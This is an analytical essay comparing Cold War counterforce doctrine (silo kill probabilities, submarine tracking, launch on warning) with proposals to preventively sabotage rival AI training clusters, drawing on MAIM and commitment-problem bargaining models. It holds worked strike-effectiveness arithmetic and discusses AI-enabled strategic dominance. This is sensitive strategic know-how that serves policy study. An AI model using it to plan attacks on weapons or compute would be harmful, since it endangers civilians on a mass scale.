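# Nuclear Counterforce Logic and Preemptive Attacks on Rival AI Training Compute

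## What is a counterforce first strike, and what is being compared with it?

A counterforce strike is an attack on an opponent's weapons and the systems that command them, rather than on its cities or economy. During the Cold War, nuclear strategists studied whether one state could destroy another's nuclear forces before they were used, and how fear of such an attack would affect both governments in a crisis. Since 2025 some analysts have asked a similar question about artificial intelligence (AI). In the best-known answer, *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that looks likely to give its owner dominance. They mostly have covert or digital sabotage in mind, though they also discuss physical attacks on data centers, which they think are probably unnecessary. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction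 (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. That doctrine depended on particular facts about missiles, bombers and submarines that may not hold for data centers.

### Counterforce, countervalue and the limits of a strike

Counterforce is usually contrasted with countervalue targeting, which the University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* describes as planning to attack an adversary's cities and industries. Counterforce reduces the enemy's ability to retaliate, whereas countervalue threatens punishment, which a state can do with a fairly small and simple arsenal.

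In *Planning for the Unthinkable*, a survey of targeting policy for the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) consider the distinction between counterforce and countervalue targets too neat. Their list of typical counterforce targets includes missile silos, air bases, submarine bases, command centers, political leaders and "war-supporting industry". The US military also includes industry in its description of countervalue targets. Many counterforce targets are in or near cities, so either kind of attack would kill millions of civilians.

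Counterforce strikes also differ in how completely they are meant to succeed. A disarming first strike aims to leave the victim too few weapons to retaliate effectively, while a damage-limiting strike aims only to reduce the retaliation. In the 1960s the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, settled for damage limiting. His *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson on the 1968 budget rejects any attempt to keep American deaths very low against the heaviest possible Soviet attack, as probably infeasible. It treats damage limiting as insurance, which need not work perfectly. The memorandum's estimates show how small the benefit might be. With the forces then approved for 1971, a combined Soviet attack on military and urban targets could kill 30 to 45 percent of Americans, and still 28 percent if the United States struck preemptively.

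Damage limitation remains an American requirement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official who leads the current nuclear strategy review, reportedly wants to give it less weight. The association would drop the requirement entirely, partly because a rival who expects a damage-limiting strike has a reason to launch early.

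A counterforce strike has better prospects against a small arsenal. Glaser and Fetter (2005) argued in *Counterforce Revisited* that the United States might destroy some or all of a new nuclear state's few weapons, and so limit damage in a way it could not against the Soviet Union. They still considered the benefits small, because American deterrence was already strong and an imperfect attack might provoke the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

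### Second strikes and mutual assured destruction

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. It depends on what survives, so an arsenal's size before the attack is a poor guide to it. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) said the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground launchers, 41 submarines with 656 launchers, the majority always hidden at sea, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. McNamara estimated that 400 of these, if delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. An attacker that eliminated four out of every five alert weapons would still face about 440, enough to cause that damage if nearly all reached their targets. McNamara noted that strategists normally use "first-strike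 capability" to mean the ability to eliminate the other side's second-strike forces, although the term could also mean merely the ability to shoot first, which every nuclear state has.

Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which both sides have a second-strike capability. Neither can attack the other without expecting its own destruction, and neither has to hurry in a crisis for fear of losing its forces. Deterrence requires that the weapons survive an attack and, as McNamara stressed, that the opponent believe their owner would use them. Stewart (1967), by contrast, argued in *Counterforce, Damage-Limiting, and Deterrence* that deterrence depends on the enemy's belief that the United States is able and willing to strike first, with second-strike forces in a supporting role.

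A short formula captures why a secure second strike discourages attack. It comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the victim, V the value of winning, D the cost of the nuclear war that follows if the strike fails, and I the cost of mounting it. Waiting preserves the status quo, which counts as zero. Striking is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, so it beats waiting only if V exceeds this threshold:

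V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, values chosen only for illustration, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile when the prize exceeds about 12. With a 10 percent chance, the prize would have to exceed 910. Submarines that an attacker cannot find push the chance of success, π, toward zero, which raises the required prize beyond anything the attacker could gain.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

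A state may strike first for defensive reasons either because it believes its opponent is about to strike (a preemptive attack) or because it believes its opponent will become more dangerous later (a preventive attack). RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, describes preemption as wanting to strike first rather than second, and prevention as wanting to fight sooner rather than later. Its model case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967, arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war in a century. Its model cases of prevention are Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

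International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defense but usually not preventive ones. The two also require different intelligence. A government considering preemption is looking at forces that already exist, and the hard part is judging whether the opponent has decided to attack. A government considering prevention has to forecast capabilities that nobody has yet, often years ahead.

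Governments have an interest in calling preventive strikes preemptive, because preemption is more respectable. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for strikes against threats that had not fully formed, and the usage spread. According to the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, officials and many analysts had confused preemption, "which is not controversial, with prevention, which is." Some attacks have features of both. RAND's example is Israel's attack on Osirak. Israel saw the threat as distant but believed it had limited time to stop it, so the preventive attack came with the time pressure more typical of a preemptive one.

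### What a frontier training effort consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and training is the process that produces it. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of data, much of it from the internet. Specialized chips then run the data through the model repeatedly, and after each step software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. One chip would take far too long, so developers link many thousands into a training cluster, with a network fast enough for them to train one model together. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the state of training, so that developers do not have to restart from the beginning after a fault.

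The cluster needs a great deal of electricity. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, reports in *AI data centers* that the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The effort also needs code and people, in proportions that change over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several overlapping stages. Pre-training, the long initial run, takes large amounts of data and compute (computing capacity, mostly in the form of these chips), while preparing data and some of the later fine-tuning take a lot of human labor.

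So only part of a training effort is tied to a site. The chips, power supply and network cables stay where they were installed, but the code, data, weights and checkpoints are files, and anyone with access to them can keep copies in another building or country. The staff's know-how isn't tied to the site either.

Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, means using its finished weights to answer questions or carry out tasks, and it can happen on different chips and in different places from training. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between inference for around a billion users and research and development. Most of the research and development half goes to work other than the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority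 of R&D compute spending*, include in this other work experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data, and models that the company never releases. If OpenAI fits their pattern, final training runs took less than a quarter of its compute. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

Training runs last long enough for outsiders to worry about them while they are under way. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, though developers have economic reasons not to let a run go much beyond nine months.

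### The disputed idea of a decisive model

The argument for attacking compute concerns a decisive model, a hypothetical AI model capable enough to give its owner a lasting military or political advantage over rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue opponents by means such as cyberweapons and advanced drones, but their nuclear deterrents would stay intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralize those deterrents, for example by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by building an effective missile defense. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes the strongest position, arguing that whoever first attains AGI that it controls dominates the latecomer in every domain, and that the latecomer cannot threaten a second strike.

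Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that last step. They point out that nuclear weapons are old, simple technology, and that the United States spreads its own across missiles, bombers and submarines that nobody can hack directly over a network. Better sensors do not change how poorly sound travels through turbulent seawater. A state that feared its arsenal was becoming a weaker deterrent could also take dangerous countermeasures, such as systems that launch automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. They think that if deterrence holds, the winner of the AI race could win proxy wars and coerce rivals abroad but still could not conquer a nuclear power.

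Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming a nuclear power has been physically possible but prohibitively expensive, and that AI could lower the cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. An AI-assisted industry that made interceptors for $100,000 would reverse that ratio. Pimpale thinks the cost of military hardware could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s. Even after the AI model was finished, its owner would still need time to build the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors.

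A government could act on one side of a question even while analysts still dispute it. RAND recounts that German leaders in 1914 believed industrialization would soon make Russia too strong to defeat, and that this belief helped push Europe into war. They had overestimated how fast Russia was growing.

Most proposed attacks on compute would be preventive, because a decisive model does not exist until somebody trains it. The literature uses the terms loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "preventive sabotage" in their abstract and later call a government superintelligence project vulnerable to "preemptive attack". "Preemptive" would fit if the rival were about to attack with a model it already had, but by then the finished weights could run somewhere other than the training cluster. Like the strike on Osirak, an attack in the last weeks of a training run would be preventive but hurried,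 because the opportunity to attack would soon pass. Glaser and Fetter's work on nuclear counterforce excludes preventive attacks on countries that do not yet have nuclear weapons. Such attacks are the closest nuclear analogue to an attack on an unfinished model.

### The points of comparison

We can compare the two cases by the target, what the attacker must know, what counts as success, what survives, and who can retaliate.

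A nuclear counterforce strike targets finished weapons and the people and equipment that would order their launch. A strike on AI compute targets a training cluster, which produces models that its owner may later put to military use. The cluster is therefore more like a laboratory or factory than a missile, and it falls where counterforce and countervalue targets overlap. It may also serve civilian customers.

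An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power must know where its weapons are at the moment of the strike, including those that move. Stopping a training run requires knowing which clusters are training the model (developers can spread a run over distant sites), how far the run has progressed, and whether copies of the checkpoints exist elsewhere. The attacker also needs reason to believe that this particular model would be decisive, a kind of guess that nobody has to make about a nuclear warhead.

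A first strike on missiles succeeds if so few warheads survive that the attacker can intercept them or bear the damage they cause. An attack on compute gains the attacker a delay, because the victim can repair, rebuild or move the work to other chips. The value of that delay depends on how long it lasts and what each side does in the meantime.

A nuclear first strike may miss some of the victim's weapons, such as a submarine at sea, a launcher on the road or a bomber already in the air, and the victim can retaliate with them. An attack on a training cluster may leave the victim with its staff, code, data, latest checkpoint and all the chips it owns or rents elsewhere. It can't retaliate with these, but it can use them to resume training.

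A disarming strike targets the forces the victim would use to retaliate, whereas an attack on a training cluster leaves the victim's armed forces and hackers intact. The victim can use any of them to retaliate against the attacker's own clusters or other targets. A nuclear-armed victim would still have all its warheads.

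## What did a disarming strike on nuclear missiles require?

A government that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival had to meet several difficult requirements at nearly the same time. It needed enough reliable warheads, and they had to land close enough to hardened silos to destroy the missiles inside. It had to know where every enemy weapon was, including those on trucks and submarines, and its strike had to arrive before the victim launched. Meeting most of these requirements was not enough, because a few surviving missiles could still destroy cities.

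Leitenberg (1985) observed in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that analysts dealt almost entirely with one part of the problem, attacks on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos. Silos don't move, so an analyst with a few estimates can calculate how many would survive.

### Accuracy against hardness

A silo's hardness is the blast pressure it can withstand, usually measured in pounds per square inch (psi). In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) put the hardness of the American Minuteman silos of the time at up to 2,000 psi. A half-megaton warhead had to explode within roughly 300 meters of the silo, a distance called the lethal radius, to produce that much pressure. An error of several hundred meters would waste a warhead aimed at a silo, though it would make little difference in an attack on a city.

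The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads should land. The standard formula for the chance that one working warhead destroys a silo needs only these two distances:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius/CEP)^2)

The formula for kill probability assumes that warheads scatter around the aim point in a bell-shaped pattern that is equally wide in every direction. The chance of a warhead landing farther away than some distance R is then 0.5^((R/CEP)^2). That chance is one half at one CEP, by definition, and 0.5^4, or about 6 percent, at two CEPs. Warheads that land beyond the lethal radius leave the silo intact, so the kill probability is one minus the chance of landing beyond that radius. *Notes on Firing Theory*, a text from the US Naval Postgraduate School, points out that people have used this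 mathematics where it is only approximate, for example where warheads scatter much more along the flight path than across it.

Accuracy matters more than explosive power. A warhead's lethal radius grows only with the cube root of its yield, because the energy of an explosion spreads through a volume. Doubling the radius takes eight times the yield. Halving the CEP has the same effect on the ratio in the formula as doubling the radius, so it is equivalent to an eightfold increase in yield. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, expresses the key quantity as yield to the power of two-thirds, divided by the square of CEP.

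The sharp boundary at the lethal radius is a simplification. According to Snyder, the US Defense Intelligence Agency developed a model in which a silo has some chance of surviving an explosion inside that radius and some chance of failing in one outside it. A silo's hardness also depends on the warhead's yield, because a higher-yield warhead pushes on the silo for longer at the same peak pressure. Snyder still considers the simple calculation a good approximation if analysts adjust the hardness for yield.

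The target country can also make a strike less effective by hardening its silos. In Leitenberg's example, an American missile of moderate accuracy and yield might do well against a Soviet silo built to withstand 300 psi, but not after the Soviets rebuilt it to withstand 2,000 psi. For this reason, Leitenberg objected to treating counterforce capability as something a country simply has or lacks. It depends on both sides' forces and on what each does first.

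### A strike on 400 silos

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker's warheads have a lethal radius of 300 meters and a CEP of 150 meters. The ratio is 2, so a working warhead destroys its silo with probability 1 − 0.5^(2²), or about 0.94. Some missiles fail to launch, break up or carry a dud. If 85 percent work, each warhead's chance of destroying its silo falls to about 0.80.

The attacker sends two warheads to each silo. The silo survives only if both fail, which happens about 4 percent of the time if the failures are independent. An attack on 400 silos therefore uses 800 warheads and leaves about 16 silos intact on average. The chance of destroying all 400 is about 0.96 to the 400th power, which comes to about 5 in 100 million when calculated without rounding the 0.96. The table shows how much the attacker would gain from better guidance and more warheads.

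| Change to the example | Warheads used | Average number of surviving silos | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 800 | 16 | 5 in 100 million |
| CEP of 75 meters | 800 | 9 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Three warheads per silo | 1,200 | 3 | 3 percent |
| CEP of 75 meters, three warheads per silo | 1,200 | 1 | 26 percent |
| CEP of 75 meters, four warheads per silo | 1,600 | Fewer than 1 | 82 percent |

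Halving the CEP makes a working warhead almost certain to destroy the silo it targets, but nine silos survive. Reliability is now the limit, because better guidance doesn't help a missile that fails to launch. The attacker can compensate by sending more warheads, but this is expensive.

The attacker could also try to shoot down any surviving missiles after launch. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, assumes the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If 16 missiles survived and each carried three warheads, the attacker would face about 50 warheads. The interceptors would stop about 24 of them, even if none were wasted on decoys.

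Small mistakes in this arithmetic can make an attack look more effective than it would be. Roberts (1978), a master's thesis for the US Air Force's Air University, found that some published calculations used expected numbers of weapons incorrectly. In the example above, an analyst might expect 1.7 of every two warheads to work and enter 1.7 in the formula as the number of warheads. The result would be fewer than four surviving silos instead of 16, because averaging first ignores the silos against which both warheads fail.

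### Shared errors and fratricide

The example assumes that each warhead fails independently of the others, which isn't true of real warheads. If both warheads aimed at a silo were on the same missile, one failed launch would remove both. If all warheads were assigned this way and every failure were a failure of the whole missile, about 61 silos would survive instead of 16. Planners can avoid this by aiming warheads from two different missiles at each silo.

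Other shared errors are harder to avoid. Bunn and Tsipis distinguish random scatter, which CEP measures, from bias, an error that pulls many warheads in the same direction. If the attacker's map places one silo 20 meters too far south, it probably does the same for the silos nearby. Local winds and small errors in the model of the earth's gravity have a similar effect. Random errors tend to average out over an attack with 2,000 warheads, but an error that all the warheads share does not. Against silos hardened to 2,000 psi, a bias of less than about 100 meters makes almost no difference, but a larger one could ruin the attack.

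In the worked example, if warheads fail independently, between 8 and 25 silos would nearly always survive. A one-in-ten chance of a hidden fault that halves the reliability of the whole force could weaken the attacker's confidence, because it creates a one-in-ten chance of leaving about 145 silos intact. Shared errors can also help the attacker. If the average chance of destroying each silo stays at 0.96 but silos tend to survive or be destroyed together, the chance of a perfect strike rises above 5 in 100 million, and a disastrous strike also becomes more likely.

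Flight tests could not remove this uncertainty. A new American ICBM typically had 25 to 30 test flights at first and then five to ten a year. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometers, while many wartime trajectories would have covered nearly 10,000. Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion. If reliability in the worked example turned out to be 75 percent rather than 85, about 35 silos would survive, twice as many as planned.

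Warheads can also interfere with one another, an effect strategists call fratricide. The first explosion over a silo gives off radiation that can destroy a second warhead arriving at the same time. A warhead that arrives a little later meets the fireball, violent winds and debris. If the attacker waits for the larger debris to fall, which can take up to 20 minutes, the next warhead still has to cross a dust cloud at several kilometers per second, and the dust can wear away its nose and throw it off course. The delay also gives the victim time to launch the missiles that the first wave missed. The dust does comparatively little harm to a rising missile, which moves much more slowly than an incoming warhead.

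Bunn and Tsipis calculated the combined effect for a Soviet attack on the 1,000 Minuteman silos. With perfect reliability, two warheads per silo would destroy 86 percent of them. With 75 percent reliability, they would destroy 72 percent, close to the figure the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were using. If any one of accuracy, reliability, yield or silo hardness were modestly worse for the attacker than expected, the figure would fall to between 66 and 68 percent. Fratricide alone would lower it to 65 percent, and fratricide combined with missiles escaping between the two waves would lower it to 56 percent. If all the uncertain quantities were unfavorable to the attacker, only 45 percent of the silos would be destroyed, even without a large bias.

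The two authors concede that this last case is unlikely, but they think an attacker has to plan for it. American officials naturally made cautious assumptions for a defender, so the Soviet attack they described to Congress was nearly flawless. But Soviet leaders would have had to consider the worst plausible outcome of attacking. Leitenberg likewise judged that most published estimates of American losses were greatly exaggerated.

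### Enough warheads for the targets

In *All You Ever Wanted To Know About MIRV and ICBM Calculations* (1973), Davis and Schilling explained how to calculate the threat from missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that can each strike a different target. They also tried to reconstruct the calculations that Albert Wohlstetter, George Rathjens and others presented in the 1969 debate over missile defense.

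Missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) seem to favor whoever shoots first. When each side has single-warhead missiles and needs two warheads per silo, an attacker uses up two missiles for every one it destroys. With ten warheads on each missile, one attacking missile can threaten five silos holding 50 warheads. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021), an article on the independent research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, defends silos but also sets out the standard case against them. In that case, such valuable targets tempt the attacker to strike and tempt their owner to "use them or lose them".

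How much the attacker gains depends on how many warheads the victim keeps in each silo. The 1,000 Minuteman silos held only 2,100 warheads. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that a third Soviet wave would have raised the share of silos destroyed from 45 to 57 percent, using 1,000 more warheads to destroy about 250, so it would have reduced the Soviet arsenal more than the American one. The Reagan administration's proposal to put 100 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, into Minuteman silos would have favored the attacker. Even allowing for bad luck and fratricide, 200 Soviet warheads, half of them unusually large, could have destroyed 770 American ones.

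The number of silos also matters. According to Leitenberg, in the early 1980s the Soviet Union had enough accurate ICBM warheads to aim two at every American launcher, but had too many launchers of its own for the United States to do the same. Comparing total arsenals, a habit Wohlstetter had criticized in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, would not have revealed this difference.

An attacker with two nuclear rivals also cannot use all its warheads on one of them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400 warheads for its nuclear forces. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), assumes that the United States would have to hold back half of its deployed arsenal to deter Russia. It concludes that a counterforce attack on China would then use too many of the remaining warheads.

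### Trucks and submarines

An attacker also has to know where the missiles are. China and Russia carry some of their ICBMs on trucks, which are easy to destroy but can drive away. If a truck can travel at 60 kilometers an hour and a warhead arrives half an hour after the last sighting, the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometers, an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. If one warhead could destroy trucks within 5 kilometers, covering that area would take at least 36 warheads. Cutting the delay to ten minutes would reduce the minimum to four. These numbers are invented, and real trucks mostly keep to roads, but the area to search grows with the square of the delay. An attacker therefore needs frequent sightings and a way to act on them quickly.

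The attacker's chances also depend on timing. Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison during peacetime, when most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. Most of the arsenal would therefore be at known locations if an attack came without warning. In a crisis, when a leader would be most likely to consider a first strike, the launchers disperse and more submarines go to sea.

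Submarines are the hardest to find. Sam Winter-Levy, an analyst of nuclear deterrence, explained in a November 2025 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly have to listen. Only low-frequency sound carries far, and modern submarines are so quiet against the background noise that they sometimes collide with one another. A submarine's owner can also jam sensors or use decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

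The attacker would have to find every missile submarine. By Winter-Levy's figures, a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, more than most plausible attackers would accept in retaliation. If the attacker had a 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines at sea, and each outcome were independent of the others, it would have only a 35 percent chance of destroying all ten.

### Launch on warning

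An ICBM takes about half an hour to reach another continent, and a country with good satellites and radars can see it coming for most of that time. Under a policy of launch on warning, the country fires its own missiles when its sensors detect an attack, before any warhead lands. It can instead ride out the attack and then decide how to respond. If it launches on warning, even a perfectly accurate strike hits empty silos.

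An attacker cannot be sure whether the victim will ride out the attack or launch its missiles on warning. A government that intends to ride out an attack might change its mind during one, and a government that threatens to launch on warning might hesitate. Leitenberg considered this uncertainty one of the main reasons estimates of a strike's success varied so widely.

The attacker can try to leave the victim too little time to launch its missiles. Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. But unless the attacker can hit everything with fast missiles, the first explosions will alert the bases that its slower missiles have not yet reached.

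Another approach is to attack the people who would order a launch and the communications that would carry the order. Leitenberg noted that such a strike could be much smaller than an attack on the missiles and could conceivably stop the victim from using them. But the attacker would be relying on nobody else having the authority, or the means, to launch. Surviving missiles would remain a danger as long as the victim could restore contact with their crews.

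Launch on warning protects missiles in silos, but it depends dangerously on sensors. There have been several false alarms, and a leader who launches because of one starts the war that the missiles were supposed to prevent. Not every country has the equipment for it. CSIS counts only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit, and thinks China's new silos will add little to its ability to retaliate unless China develops a better warning system and a well-practiced procedure for launching under attack.

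### Are today's arsenals still secure?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press reopened the debate with "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), which they summarize in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles are undermining hardening, better sensors are making weapons easier to find, and arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer targets. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and they now put the chance at about 90 percent.

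In 1983 Bunn and Tsipis regarded submarine missiles as too inaccurate to use against silos, so the attacker had to rely on ICBMs, which took half an hour to arrive. Submarine missiles, which can arrive fastest, can now destroy silos too. According to Ludvik's *Article Review 88* (2017), Lieber and Press think accuracy also solves the problem of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion ruins the warhead behind it. If an accurate warhead explodes, it destroys its silo, so the loss of the second warhead no longer matters. The attacker can assign extra warheads to cover for those that fail in flight.

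Suppose an attacker fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead independently had a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. On average, two silos would survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be 13 percent. Firing three warheads at each silo would raise that chance to 82 percent.

Later work supports the view that silos are vulnerable. Snyder calculates that even conventional American cruise missiles, with an accuracy of about 3 meters, typically have well above a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo. CSIS modeled an American nuclear attack on China's silos and found that none would survive today, and that no more than two or three would survive in 2035 even if China had filled its new silo fields with ready missiles by then. Silos still force an attacker to use many warheads, and their missiles can launch on warning, but silos look like a poor way to ride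 out an accurate attack.

The evidence about hidden weapons is weaker. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States had put great effort into tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and that scholars had badly underestimated its success. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised the research but predicted that opponents would object to how often words such as "likely" and "could have" appear in the account of what American intelligence achieved. Long and Green had warned readers not to confuse their claims with stronger ones.

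Lieber and Press say that for periods of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at this from the 1960s to the 1980s, but attributes this partly to noisy Soviet submarines and geography. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic, whereas American submarines can sail straight into two oceans.

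Ludvik points out that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data, so they could show how vulnerable submarines once were but not how vulnerable they are now. In their 2019 letter, *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas made the narrower objection that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for doubting the survival of the American submarine force, though Snyder's own calculations suggest that silos would fare badly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy cites an analysis in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least another 20 years.

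CSIS describes China's missile submarines as far noisier than American or Russian ones and says China keeps one of its six on patrol at a time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* reports a Pentagon estimate that China has replaced all the older missiles on these submarines with the longer-range JL-3. The older missiles could not reach the continental United States from waters near China. CSIS thinks even the JL-3 could not reach most of the American homeland from the protected waters where the submarines would probably have to stay.

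In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missile launchers. Israel did much better against Iran's in June 2025, after years of intelligence work and with drones already smuggled into the country. It claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, which CSIS puts at a third of Iran's force, and Iran's salvos shrank from 150 missiles in the first two waves to tens. This was a remarkable success at limiting damage from conventional missiles, but an attacker that destroyed only a third of an enemy's nuclear launchers, after the enemy had already fired many of its missiles, would have suffered a catastrophe.

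Results for one country may also not apply to another. Lieber and Press mapped how well sensors could watch North Korea's roads, but Ludvik notes that they concede in a footnote that the findings do not apply directly to countries as large as Russia or China. In the CSIS model, Chinese mobile missiles fare very poorly in peacetime and better on high alert. In the 2030s, a strike on a larger, dispersed force could leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS still calls limiting the damage a very difficult mission. An aircraft or drone waiting overhead for a truck to appear needs control of the air, which the United States might not have over China. CSIS also attributes the vulnerability of China's missiles to its particular choice of forces and does not conclude that all nuclear arsenals are vulnerable.

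On this evidence, Lieber and Press are right about silos and probably right that mobile launchers are getting easier to find. Nobody has shown publicly that a state could find all of a major rival's dispersed launchers and submarines at once. The cheap sensor networks in Pimpale's AI forecast do not exist yet.

People who agree on how many weapons would likely survive a strike can still disagree about whether those weapons would deter it. The American official Paul Nitze argued in the 1970s that the Soviet Union might destroy most American ICBMs with a small part of its force, and that Washington would then not retaliate for fear of losing its cities. According to Leitenberg, opponents such as Richard Garwin and McGeorge Bundy replied that the attack would fail, and that Soviet leaders could never count on the Americans not to retaliate. In 1983 the Reagan administration in effect accepted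 having vulnerable silos because its submarines and bombers were not vulnerable. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes similarly optimistic people today, who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough.

The historical record gives the optimists some support. Ludvik finds that strong nuclear powers considered disarming weaker ones in several crises but never did so, partly because of the weaker states' conventional forces and alliances. The United States also had a large advantage over the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Henry Kissinger, quoted by Leitenberg, counted 60 to 70 truly strategic Soviet weapons against about 2,000 American ones.

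## Why might a state attack a rival's AI training before it finishes?

A government that considered attacking a rival's unfinished AI model would be worried about its own position in a few years' time, whereas strong nuclear powers that considered disarming weaker ones in past crises were concerned with weapons that already existed. Political scientists trace preventive wars, which are driven by this kind of worry about the future, to a commitment problem, meaning that a state about to become stronger cannot make a believable promise about how it will use its strength.

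### The commitment problem

War is puzzling if leaders are rational, because it destroys things the two sides could have divided. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments don't instead agree on roughly the outcome a war would produce. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025) summarizes Fearon's two main answers. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is that states have trouble committing themselves to an agreement, which can lead to war even when neither side is hiding anything.

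Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, of which 10 comes this year and 90 in later years (these numbers are invented). Today each has an even chance of winning a war in which the winner takes everything, and each would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. Fighting now is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each state, so both would do better with a permanent split of 45 to 55.

Next year, however, one of them will have a 90 percent chance of winning a war. It could then expect 81 − 10 = 71 from fighting over the remaining 90, so it will not settle for less than 71, whatever it promised earlier. That leaves at most 19 for the other state. Even if the rising state also gives up all of this year's 10, the declining state gets 29 from peace and 40 from war, so it attacks. It may do so even if it does not expect to be attacked, because, as Fearon pointed out, it fears the peace it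 would have to accept once its rival was stronger.

Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) found the same mechanism in preventive wars, preemptive attacks and disputes over things that give their owner more bargaining power later. In each case, the problem is caused by a large, rapid shift in power. If the rising state's chance of victory rose only to 55 percent, the declining state could expect 30.5 from a later war, and its rival would have to offer at least that much to avoid one. Adding this year's 10 would make peace worth 40.5, slightly more than fighting now. A slower shift would also help. If half of the total value came before the shift, the rising state could hand over up to 50 in advance.

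### A rival close to a decisive model

In the AI version, the country with the leading model is the rising state, and its rival believes that the current training run will cause a large, rapid shift in power. Delaney argues that the rival could accept the leader having superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field, if the leader could guarantee that it would share the economic gains and leave other countries alone. Accepting that offer would be far better than risking a nuclear war. But the rival has to judge the offer before the model exists, and the leader would decide whether to honor it afterwards, when nobody could punish it for changing its mind.

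In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers how the United States could make such a promise binding. It could write a rule into its AI's behavior specification that forbids the AI to help overthrow foreign governments and requires it to block any attempt to build a replacement without the rule. Delaney suspects that Washington would be reluctant to restrict itself that much. China would also need a way to check that the model in use followed the published rule.

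Sharing the technology itself would raise the problem Powell described with sources of future power. If the leading state gave its rival chips or a copy of the model, the rival would lose its reason to attack but would be stronger in every later dispute. The leading state might then wonder whether it could trust the rival's promises.

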